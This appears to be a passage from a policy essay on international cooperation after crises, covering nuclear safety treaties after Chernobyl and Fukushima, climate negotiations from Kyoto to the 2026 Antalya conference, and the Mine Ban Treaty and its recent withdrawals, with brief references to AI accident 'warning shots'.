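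Public campaigns played a small part in the conventions, unlike the campaigns against fallout and spray cans. Chernobyl strengthened the anti-nuclear movement in West Germany and elsewhere, but its campaigners wanted to shut reactors down, and most of the governments in Vienna wanted to keep them running. The Japan Times (2017) reported from declassified records that Japan had worked to protect nuclear power at the Tokyo summit, which it hosted. Mentions of "radiation" and "concerns" disappeared from the draft of the summit's statement on the accident.

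Public opinion still mattered to the delegates. In the IAEA records of the September conference, one delegate says that world opinion demanded accurate and early information, and another says that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake. Governments were trying to reassure a frightened public, and a treaty on warnings was a quick way to do it.

### The slower work on prevention

The American response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania became the model for much of the later safety work. On 28 March a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of one of the plant's reactors. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The federal regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and in December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members'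 plants and compares their performance. Other governments studied the accident but treated it as an American failure that American rules could fix. The IAEA, however, began sending safety review teams to countries that invited them.

In 1989, after Chernobyl, nuclear operators in East and West formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends engineers from some plants to examine how others are run, and they report in confidence to the operator of the plant they reviewed. Companies had a strong reason to take part, because Chernobyl had shown that one operator's accident could turn the public against all of them. The confidentiality encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the reviews work.

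Governments took longer to agree on a treaty on reactor safety. Officials had suggested one since the 1960s, but serious work began only after a conference in 1991. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It covers only civil nuclear power stations on land and requires its parties to have safety laws, a regulator, emergency plans, and enough money and trained staff. The preamble commits them to general principles and leaves detailed standards to the IAEA's guidelines.

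The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on a shared interest in safety and has no penalties, so its drafters called it an "incentive convention". Every three years each party submits a report on its own plants, and the other parties question it at a review meeting. These reviews examine governments' written reports, whereas the World Association of Nuclear Operators sends people to look at the plants.

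By 2005 every country with a working nuclear power station had joined the convention, and that year's review meeting concluded that all the parties present were complying. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA history, whose chapter on the convention is by IAEA lawyers, says this record has disproved early pessimism about the reviews. This record is weak evidence, because the duties are general enough for almost any government to claim that it meets them. For example, the convention requires countries to separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, yet Japan's regulator at the time was part of the ministry that promoted it.

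On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. Japan gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's. IAEA members responded with a non-binding action plan that encouraged more safety reviews. Most of the fallout fell on Japan or the Pacific, so other countries suffered much less than in 1986. They also already had treaties on warning and assistance, and the measures left to negotiate would cost more. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make owners bring old reactors closer to modern standards. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration with similar aims. The convention had 98 parties in December 2025, according to the IAEA.

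### Do warning shots produce cooperation?

People who expect an AI accident to bring governments together often cite Chernobyl. COVID-19 was a far larger shock than Chernobyl, but the treaty that followed it is still unfinished. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, and the agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

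Negotiators missed the first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. Developing countries fear handing over samples and genetic data with no guarantee of getting vaccines in return, while richer countries want to let users consult the data anonymously (Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). In September one of the agreement's negotiators warned about the effects of delay (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found that some delegations saw no reason to rush. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Governments now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026) and have planned three more rounds before then.

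One explanation for these different results is that a shock leads to an agreement only if five conditions already hold: a capable international institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and someone has a solution ready.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
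| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Aligned interests | Partly | Yes, on warnings and aid | No, on binding safety rules | Partly |
| Solution ready | An abandoned draft | Recent guidelines | A proposed amendment | Partly |
| International result | Voluntary guidelines | Two treaties in five months | Non-binding plan | Treaty adopted, not yet open for signature |

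The pattern is plausible, but four cases cannot establish it. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. An institution existed in all four cases, so its presence cannot explain why the results differed, though a treaty might have been impossible without one. It is also hard to judge whether interests were "aligned" except by looking at what governments later agreed to.

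Adding a fifth case would not help much, because the choice of cases affects the answer. These are famous events that people already cite in arguments about AI. The Bravo test of 1954 also caused alarm around the world, but the test ban took another nine years. How to classify the outcomes is also debatable. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which are binding and require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. SARS therefore counts as a success unless only new treaties qualify. COVID-19 was hardly a warning shot, because it was itself a global catastrophe that killed millions of people.

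Comparing the IAEA's decisions before and after Chernobyl is more informative. Its members gave up on a treaty in the 1960s and chose voluntary guidelines in the early 1980s, but within five months of the accident they made much the same ideas binding. The agency and most of its members were the same as before. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, which may have made the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but his government first responded to the accident with secrecy. The explosion almost certainly explains why the two conventions came in 1986. It had much less effect on plans that would have required more of governments. Blix said that September that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards, but its members have never adopted them.

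## Climate change from Kyoto to Paris and after

When governments began negotiating over climate change in 1991, they had just agreed in London to end CFC production in rich countries. The ozone talks had produced a general convention first and a protocol with targets two years later, and the climate negotiators copied this sequence. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The US Senate approved it unanimously, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" interference with the climate. It requires governments to report their emissions but not to cut them (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, 2026).

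### Why carbon dioxide was harder than CFCs

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company could sell substitutes to the same customers. Coal, oil and gas, by contrast, supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy in 1990, and steelworks, cars, farms and home heating all ran on them. Coal companies had no similar substitute to sell, because solar electricity cost many times as much as power from coal.

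The American government had expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the costs and benefits of the Kyoto Protocol for the United States, using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They put the cost at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. Later research has raised estimates of climate damage considerably, so the true balance was probably better, but officials in the 1990s had figures like these.

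Part of the gap comes from timing, because governments pay for emissions cuts now and most of the avoided damage lies decades ahead. A government that discounts future benefits at 4 percent a year values $100 of damage avoided in fifty years at about $14 today, compared with about $61 at a rate of 1 percent. Economists still disagree about the right rate.

The climate treaties also lacked the trade ban that made staying out of the Montreal Protocol costly. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but making almost any manufactured product uses some fossil fuel, so a similar ban would have covered most of world trade. Without a ban, production could move to countries without emissions targets. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto targets cut emissions inside the countries that accepted them by about 7 percent. They found no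 reduction in the emissions from those countries' consumption, because the countries imported more carbon-intensive goods.

### Kyoto and the countries that left

In 1995 the parties agreed that the first protocol would set new targets only for rich countries, which had produced most of the carbon dioxide people had added to the air. Developing countries would have no deadline, whereas the Montreal Protocol had given them a later one.

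The US Senate objected before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Chuck Hagel and Robert Byrd, the West Virginia senator who had opposed the acid rain bills. The resolution opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Some senators who wanted a climate treaty also voted for it, so the Senate was less hostile than the 95–0 vote implies. But ratification would need 67 votes, and the protocol adopted that December did not meet the Senate's condition.

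The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels during 2008–2012, with a 7 percent cut for the United States. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only if it was ratified by industrial countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent, so without it the protocol needed Russia's ratification. Russia's target required no cuts because its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy. It ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

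Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by the end of the 2000s they were well above that level. A country that missed its target by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the penalty applied only if the country remained a party and accepted a target for that period. In December 2011 Canada gave a year's notice that it was leaving. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of foreign emission credits. Canada's withdrawal is a clear example of Barrett's point that members can escape punishment by leaving. Japan and Russia remained parties but refused targets for the second period.

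All the countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets met them, though several did so by buying credits. Many of the largest reductions, like Bulgaria's, resulted from the end of communism. Factories in China and India could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. These credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some plants appear to have produced more of it to destroy. Meanwhile, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

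### From Copenhagen to self-chosen pledges

Governments hoped to agree on a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in December 2009. The old division between developed and developing countries no longer matched emissions, since China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter. But China and India would not accept binding limits, and the United States would not accept limits that did not also apply to them. On the last day, President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. A few countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected. Because the parties had never adopted voting rules for such decisions, they worked by consensus, and the conference could only "take note" of the accord.

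Most of the Copenhagen Accord survived anyway. It invited each country to set its own target, and rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, a goal they first met in 2022. It also recognised 2°C of warming as a limit. *The risk of climate ruin* traces the limit back at least as far as a European Union decision in 1996, and notes that governments never said what chance of exceeding it they would accept.

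The Paris Agreement of December 2015 centred the system on targets that countries choose for themselves. Its parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each party submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which should be stronger than its last. Countries report their progress, experts review the reports, and every five years the parties assess whether the pledges together are enough to meet the goal. Countries are legally required to submit pledges but not to achieve them, and the compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

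American law explains some of this design. Obama could join without a Senate vote only if the agreement added little to the duties the Senate had approved in 1992. In the final hours, American lawyers noticed the word "shall" in a sentence on rich countries adopting economy-wide targets. The conference changed it to "should" and treated the original as a typing error.

*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* credits the design of the Paris Agreement with achieving maximum participation, since every member of the 1992 convention signed. This fits Barrett's model, in which a treaty can attract many members by asking little of them. The argument for Paris was that review and embarrassment would raise the pledges over time, as "tote-board diplomacy" was supposed to have done for acid rain. The Paris temperature goals come with no method for deciding what each country should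 contribute, unlike the critical loads that negotiators used in the 1990s to divide up sulphur cuts.

### A disaster threshold in the laboratory

Governments might keep to a temperature limit without the threat of penalties if they all feared that crossing it would cause the same disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with students in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

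Each player had €31, including €11 for buying poker chips that represented emission cuts. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every purchased chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group total and announced what they would contribute, but they did not have to keep their word.

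Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Each player's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine kept their promises and bought their shares, a free rider who bought none would save €6 but lose €15.75, because the disaster would follow. Eight of these ten groups avoided the disaster.

Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. In that range, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Together with the €0.05 payment, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. This makes the game a prisoners' dilemma again, and none of these groups avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about how much money the disaster would cost, by contrast, made little difference.

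Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a chip lowers the risk by five percentage points, which is worth €0.75, too little to justify buying it. If the range narrows to between 145 and 155, a chip is worth €1.50, which is enough. No group succeeded with the wider range, and four of ten succeeded with the narrower one. The theory therefore predicted where cooperation would collapse better than how often it would succeed.

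These players made one decision each, whereas governments meet every year and can learn more about the danger over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play ten rounds and gave some groups a warning halfway through that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. With a threshold of $120, the middle of the range, nine of ten groups would have succeeded when they knew the figure from the start, seven of ten when they received a precise warning, and three of ten when they received no warning. With so few groups, the difference between a precise warning and none could be due to chance. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce the real uncertainty to near zero.

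The students in the experiment had equal wealth, faced a loss within the hour, and did not have to answer to voters or oil companies. Cooperation still collapsed, so removing the usual political obstacles would not necessarily save a climate treaty. The experiment cannot show how much of the actual failure comes from uncertainty about thresholds. Governments did not know of an exact threshold for the ozone layer either, but they cooperated because the cuts were worth making anyway. Climate change also probably has no single threshold, since much of the damage grows gradually as temperatures rise.

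### What the climate movement won

The 1.5°C goal came from small island states, which had the most to lose. They campaigned for it at Copenhagen under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", with support from environmental groups, but failed. In Paris the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries behind it. Large emitters could accept the goal because it did not commit any of them to a particular cut. But it led governments to ask the UN's climate science panel to study the figure, and the panel reported in 2018 that meeting the goal would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted that date as a national target.

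Campaigners had more direct influence on national laws. Friends of the Earth ran a three-year campaign for what became Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a binding target for 2050 and created an independent committee to monitor progress. The campaign group Urgenda sued the Dutch government, and in 2019 the country's Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In 2018 the Swedish student Greta Thunberg began a school strike that grew into demonstrations by several million people the following year. Germany passed its first climate law within months, and its constitutional court forced parliament to strengthen the law in 2021 after young people sued.

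Twenty-seven law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu decided in 2019 to seek an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice. They persuaded Vanuatu's government, which spent several years recruiting other governments, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly requested the opinion without a vote. Unlike the activists in Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model, the students had a sympathetic government, and they worked through it to reach high-emitting countries.

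In July 2025 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that a state's Paris pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that 1.5°C is now the parties' primary temperature goal. It also found that customary international law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they are outside the treaties. A government that fails to control emissions, including by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing their production, may be breaking international law, and may owe compensation if an injured state can prove the link to its losses. The opinion is advisory, so it does not oblige any state to pay. It will influence climate policy mainly through national courts and by strengthening the negotiating position of vulnerable countries.

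Campaigners did not win binding international limits, and they lost several of the largest national fights. A bill to cap American emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate the next year. France suspended a fuel tax increase in 2018 after the "yellow vest" protests. The United States passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and Congress repealed many of them three years later. These measures put visible costs on particular voters or industries, whereas the ban on CFCs in spray cans had imposed few such costs. In 2023 the annual UN conference, held in Dubai, called for a transition away from fossil fuels. It was the first such decision to refer to all fossil fuels, but it set no schedule for any country.

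### Clubs, smaller agreements and border charges

Nordhaus proposed in 2015 to replace voluntary treaties with a climate club. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country example, the tariff is the penalty that makes joining better than staying out. In Nordhaus's simulations, only groups making minimal cuts were stable without penalties, while small tariffs could hold together a large club with substantial cuts.

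In the simulations, the tariffs were less effective at keeping countries in the club when the carbon price was high, although higher prices would bring larger emissions cuts. The simulations also did not include retaliation by countries outside the club. China or the United States would probably retaliate, and a tariff on all goods would break existing trade rules unless governments changed them. Some countries would also have to start the club while most of the market was still outside it. The G7 founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common carbon price and no tariffs.

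The political scientist David Victor argued in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that the climate negotiations had too many participants and should have focused on policies, because governments cannot promise a level of emissions that depends partly on economic growth and the weather. He wanted a small group of large emitters to bargain as countries do over trade, with each stating what it would do alone and what more it would do if others responded. The members of the G20, excluding the African Union, produce 76 percent of global emissions, so such a group could cover most of the problem. Small island states object that it would exclude the countries that pressed hardest for the 1.5°C limit. The large emitters also already meet regularly and have not reached such a bargain, which suggests that the number of participants is only part of the problem.

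The European Union has gone furthest in practice. Its factories pay for their carbon dioxide emissions, and since January 2026 it has applied a matching charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the European price is €80 a tonne and the manufacturer has already paid €10 a tonne at home. The importer then owes €140 once the full charge applies in 2034. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce their own carbon prices, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU.

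China and India call the charge protectionism, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization. Exporters can avoid much of it by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. The charge protects European factories from leakage better than it reduces emissions abroad, because most countries use most of their steel and electricity at home. Its advantage over a club is that one large market can introduce it without waiting for a treaty.

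### How much credit does Paris deserve?

Before the Paris Agreement the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to PBS's *Climate fighting efforts have barely moved the needle, UN report finds*. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Emissions are still growing, but average growth has slowed from 1.7 percent a year up to the middle of the last decade to 0.8 percent since, according to the agency's summary of the report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

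The agency has said the agreement played a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) gives more credit to technology, attributing a recent one-year drop in the projection from 3.1°C to 2.8°C to the spread of solar panels and electric vehicles in China and Europe. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of 2015 predicted.

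Cheap solar power was partly the result of government policy. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar electricity to the grid. This created a market large enough for Chinese manufacturers to build huge factories with their own government's support, and the price of panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. No treaty required Germany's price guarantee, though a strong environmental movement and the Kyoto target made it easier to defend. China supported its manufacturers because it wanted a new export industry and less polluted cities.

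Most of the progress on emissions probably came from national policies and falling costs, with the treaties helping by giving governments a shared goal and regular occasions to announce commitments. Nobody can measure that help well, because almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, leaving no comparison group like the one researchers used for acid rain. Governments might also have adopted the same policies without the agreement. In the terms of the ten-country example, the cost of a cut has fallen far enough in electricity generation that many countries now gain by acting alone. It has fallen much less in steelmaking, aviation and farming, where a treaty would still have to overcome free riding.

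Projected warming under current policies also did not fall between the 2025 and 2026 reports, and the projection that assumes countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3°C to 2.6°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed this to the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions. If countries also meet their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

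The 2026 report no longer treats limiting warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot as achievable. In its most ambitious remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. Emissions would have to fall 45 percent from 2025 levels by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent. The world would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and it is uncertain whether this is possible. Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

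### The American exit and the Antalya conference

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. On 7 January he had ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which no country had left before. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the formal notice was given on 27 February 2026, so the country remains a party until 27 February 2027.

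Leaving the convention could have longer-lasting effects than leaving the Paris Agreement. President Joe Biden rejoined the agreement in 2021 without consulting the Senate, but only members of the convention can belong to the agreement. A future president might therefore need 67 senators to approve the convention again. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 approval would still be valid, and Freedman and colleagues describe the president's power to leave without Congress as a legal grey area. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. In *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, Harlan (2026) attributes the rise to a cold winter and to electricity demand from new data centres for artificial intelligence.

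The 2026 annual conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November, almost 50 hours late, without adopting its main political text, the proposed Antalya Pact. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the final draft promoted carbon capture but did not mention fossil fuels, and that the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected it. At Copenhagen and many later meetings, critics had blamed the consensus rule for letting reluctant countries weaken a text. In Antalya, countries that wanted stronger action also used the rule to block a text they considered worse than the Dubai decision.

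Host government sources gave a different account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the European Union then objected to provisions on trade. Both accounts could be true if they describe different drafts.

The parties did agree on 36 other items, including rules for talks on finance and a three-year extension of work on helping employees and communities through the transition. Mynet's *Antalya'da düzenlenen COP31 sona erdi* points out that most earlier conferences also ended without an overall political text, which became usual only in 2021, so the conference was less of a collapse than the headlines suggested. Russia, Saudi Arabia and other Arab states refused to extend the programme of talks on cutting emissions, which was a more practical loss than the missing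 political text. Negotiators will return to the programme in Bonn in June 2027, by which time the United States will no longer be a party to the convention.

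## The landmine ban and the campaigns that copied it

In Antalya in 2026, a consensus rule let a minority of governments block the conference's main text. The same rule frustrated UN talks on landmines in the mid-1990s, so the governments that wanted a ban wrote their own treaty outside those talks. They completed the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, in about fourteen months, without the support of the United States, Russia or China. Campaigners against several other weapons have since tried to do the same.

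### Six organisations and a conference in Ottawa

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or disturbs it, and it can stay dangerous for decades. Professional armies mostly laid mines to protect positions or slow an attack. In the civil wars of Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, fighters also laid them in fields and villages, often to drive people away. Charities that cleared mines or fitted artificial legs saw the harm before most governments did.

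In 1991 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German charity Medico International agreed to start a joint campaign. Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights joined them, and the six launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Brem and Rutherford (2001), in *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?*, report that at most 70 organisations attended its first conference in 1993. By 1999 the campaign claimed more than 1,300 members.

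At the time, the main treaty on mines was a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol restricted the use of mines but did not ban them. Governments met in 1995 and 1996 to revise it by consensus. They agreed to ban mines that detectors cannot find, after a delay of up to nine years, and to require mines outside marked areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. Russia, China, India and the United States all said they still needed mines, so the talks could not produce a ban.

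Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. It circulated a declaration beforehand, and the roughly 50 governments that endorsed it could take part fully, while others could observe. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even allies by inviting everyone back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the first draft, and 111 countries came to discuss it in Vienna in February 1997.

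Delegates finished the text in Oslo that September, with the campaign taking part in the negotiations. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto. The United States arrived with five demands, presented as a single package. They included exceptions for Korea and for antipersonnel mines packed together with antitank mines, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The American delegates could only try to persuade the others, and they failed. In December 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect on 1 March 1999.

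### How campaigners changed the argument

Two political scientists wrote the best-known accounts of the campaign's methods, Richard Price in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) and Rutherford in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). Rutherford had lost both legs after a mine explosion in Somalia and had testified about landmines to the US Senate.

Both describe how campaigners used information to get governments' attention. Campaigners said mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians, and that as many as 200 million mines might be in the ground. Rutherford accepts that many of the figures were inflated. An estimate of 10 million mines in Afghanistan, already reduced from 35 million, would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 a day for nine years. Few people questioned such numbers until the months before the signing. By then reporters had met many survivors,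 so they had evidence of the harm that didn't depend on the estimates.

The campaigners also stigmatised the weapon by arguing that it broke rules governments already accepted, a technique Price calls grafting. The laws of war forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or that harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. An American official, Robert Sherman, replied that no shell or bomb can distinguish a child from a soldier either. The argument about proportion was harder to answer, because a commander who lays a mine cannot know who will be nearby when it explodes years later.

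The landmine campaign made governments explain in public why they still needed mines, whereas campaigners against a weapon normally have to show why governments should ban it. Support from soldiers helped. In April 1996 fifteen retired American military leaders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the 1991 Gulf War, called for a ban in a full-page newspaper advertisement. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had strongly influenced South Africa's decision to ban mines.

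Campaigners also drafted treaty language and sent recommendations to the governments preparing the text. Austria's draft remained the basis for the talks, so the campaign's slogan, "No exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", probably mattered more than its drafting. Reporters and small delegations could easily use the slogan to judge any proposed change, including the American package.

Britain changed its policy on landmines after the Labour Party, which had promised a ban, won the election of May 1997. Labour's victory explains the change better than the visit Diana, Princess of Wales, made to a minefield in Angola that January, though she often gets the credit. Diana and British charities may have had more influence on what the new government did next. It at first kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, but soon gave it up.

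Realists, who explain treaties mainly by states' security interests, would say that countries gave up a weapon they did not need. Rutherford's own figures partly support this. In the Middle East 71 percent of states opposed the treaty, compared with fewer than 7 percent in the Americas. Public support did not overcome military objections. In a 1996 poll 83 percent of Russians, 82 percent of Indians and 60 percent of Americans wanted their country to sign a ban, but none of the three governments signed. The campaign best explains why governments took up mines rather than some other weapon, but so many could agree to the ban because giving up mines did little to weaken their militaries.

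### Stockpiles and casualties

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which is the treaty's clearest achievement.

The ban's effect on casualties is harder to judge. The campaign's annual report, the *Landmine Monitor*, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. New wars then pushed the numbers up. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) gives 7,093 casualties for 2020 and about 4,700 for 2022. The newest *Landmine Monitor* counts at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

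These figures include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, and they omit unrecorded casualties. The earlier figure of 26,000 a year was an estimate, so comparing it with the count for 2025 would suggest a fall of nearly three-quarters that nobody has measured.

Half the casualties in 2025 were in two countries outside the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where people were returning to mined land after the war. This does not prove that membership protects civilians, since governments that are fighting or expect to fight are less likely to join.

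Clearance depends heavily on a few donors. Five provided 62 percent of the money in 2025, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The United States has long been one of the largest donors, although it never joined the treaty. Its freeze on foreign aid in 2025 stalled some programmes and ended others, as APP's *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* reports.

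### Does the norm bind countries outside the treaty?

The ban is a treaty, so it binds only the states that have joined it. It could bind other states as customary law, which develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A large 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban, did not find that antipersonnel mines were already illegal for all states, because several important states still claimed a right to use them. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it.

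The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that the norm set by the landmine treaty changed the behaviour of some states that refused to join. The United States stopped making antipersonnel mines in 1997 and used almost none for three decades after the Gulf War. China has not joined either, but it has regularly voted for the UN resolution supporting the treaty. More than 50 countries once made these mines. Human Rights Watch counts 15 outside the treaty that still make them or keep the option open. It lists five countries as apparently producing or developing them now, and China is not among them.

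Part of the American restraint began before the treaty, in 1992, when Congress banned landmine exports at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy. Leahy worked closely with the Vietnam veterans' group, so the campaign deserves some of the credit that people give to the treaty. The restraint was also limited. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the 2026 *Landmine Monitor* lists possible American use. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

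The risk to their reputation seems to have discouraged governments outside the treaty from using mines if they had little need for them, but it has not stopped one that thought mines would help it in a major war.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Finland followed in July and Poland in August. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, and each took effect six months after notice. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the number of parties to 162.

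All five governments cited the threat from Russia. They had joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, was the last of the five to join. It now plans to start making a million mines in 2028, roughly the number it destroyed after joining. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, more than a quarter of the number that the treaty's parties have destroyed.

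Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the conflict is over. Instead, Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some dropped by drones. The drafters included the wartime rule because a ban on a weapon matters most during a war, but the rule also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave the treaty beforehand.

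Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine campaign, thinks the five governments mainly want to show their people that they are doing something, and she asks how mines could stop drones. Mines cannot stop drones, but armies still have to cross land, and Russian minefields that combined antitank and antipersonnel mines helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023.

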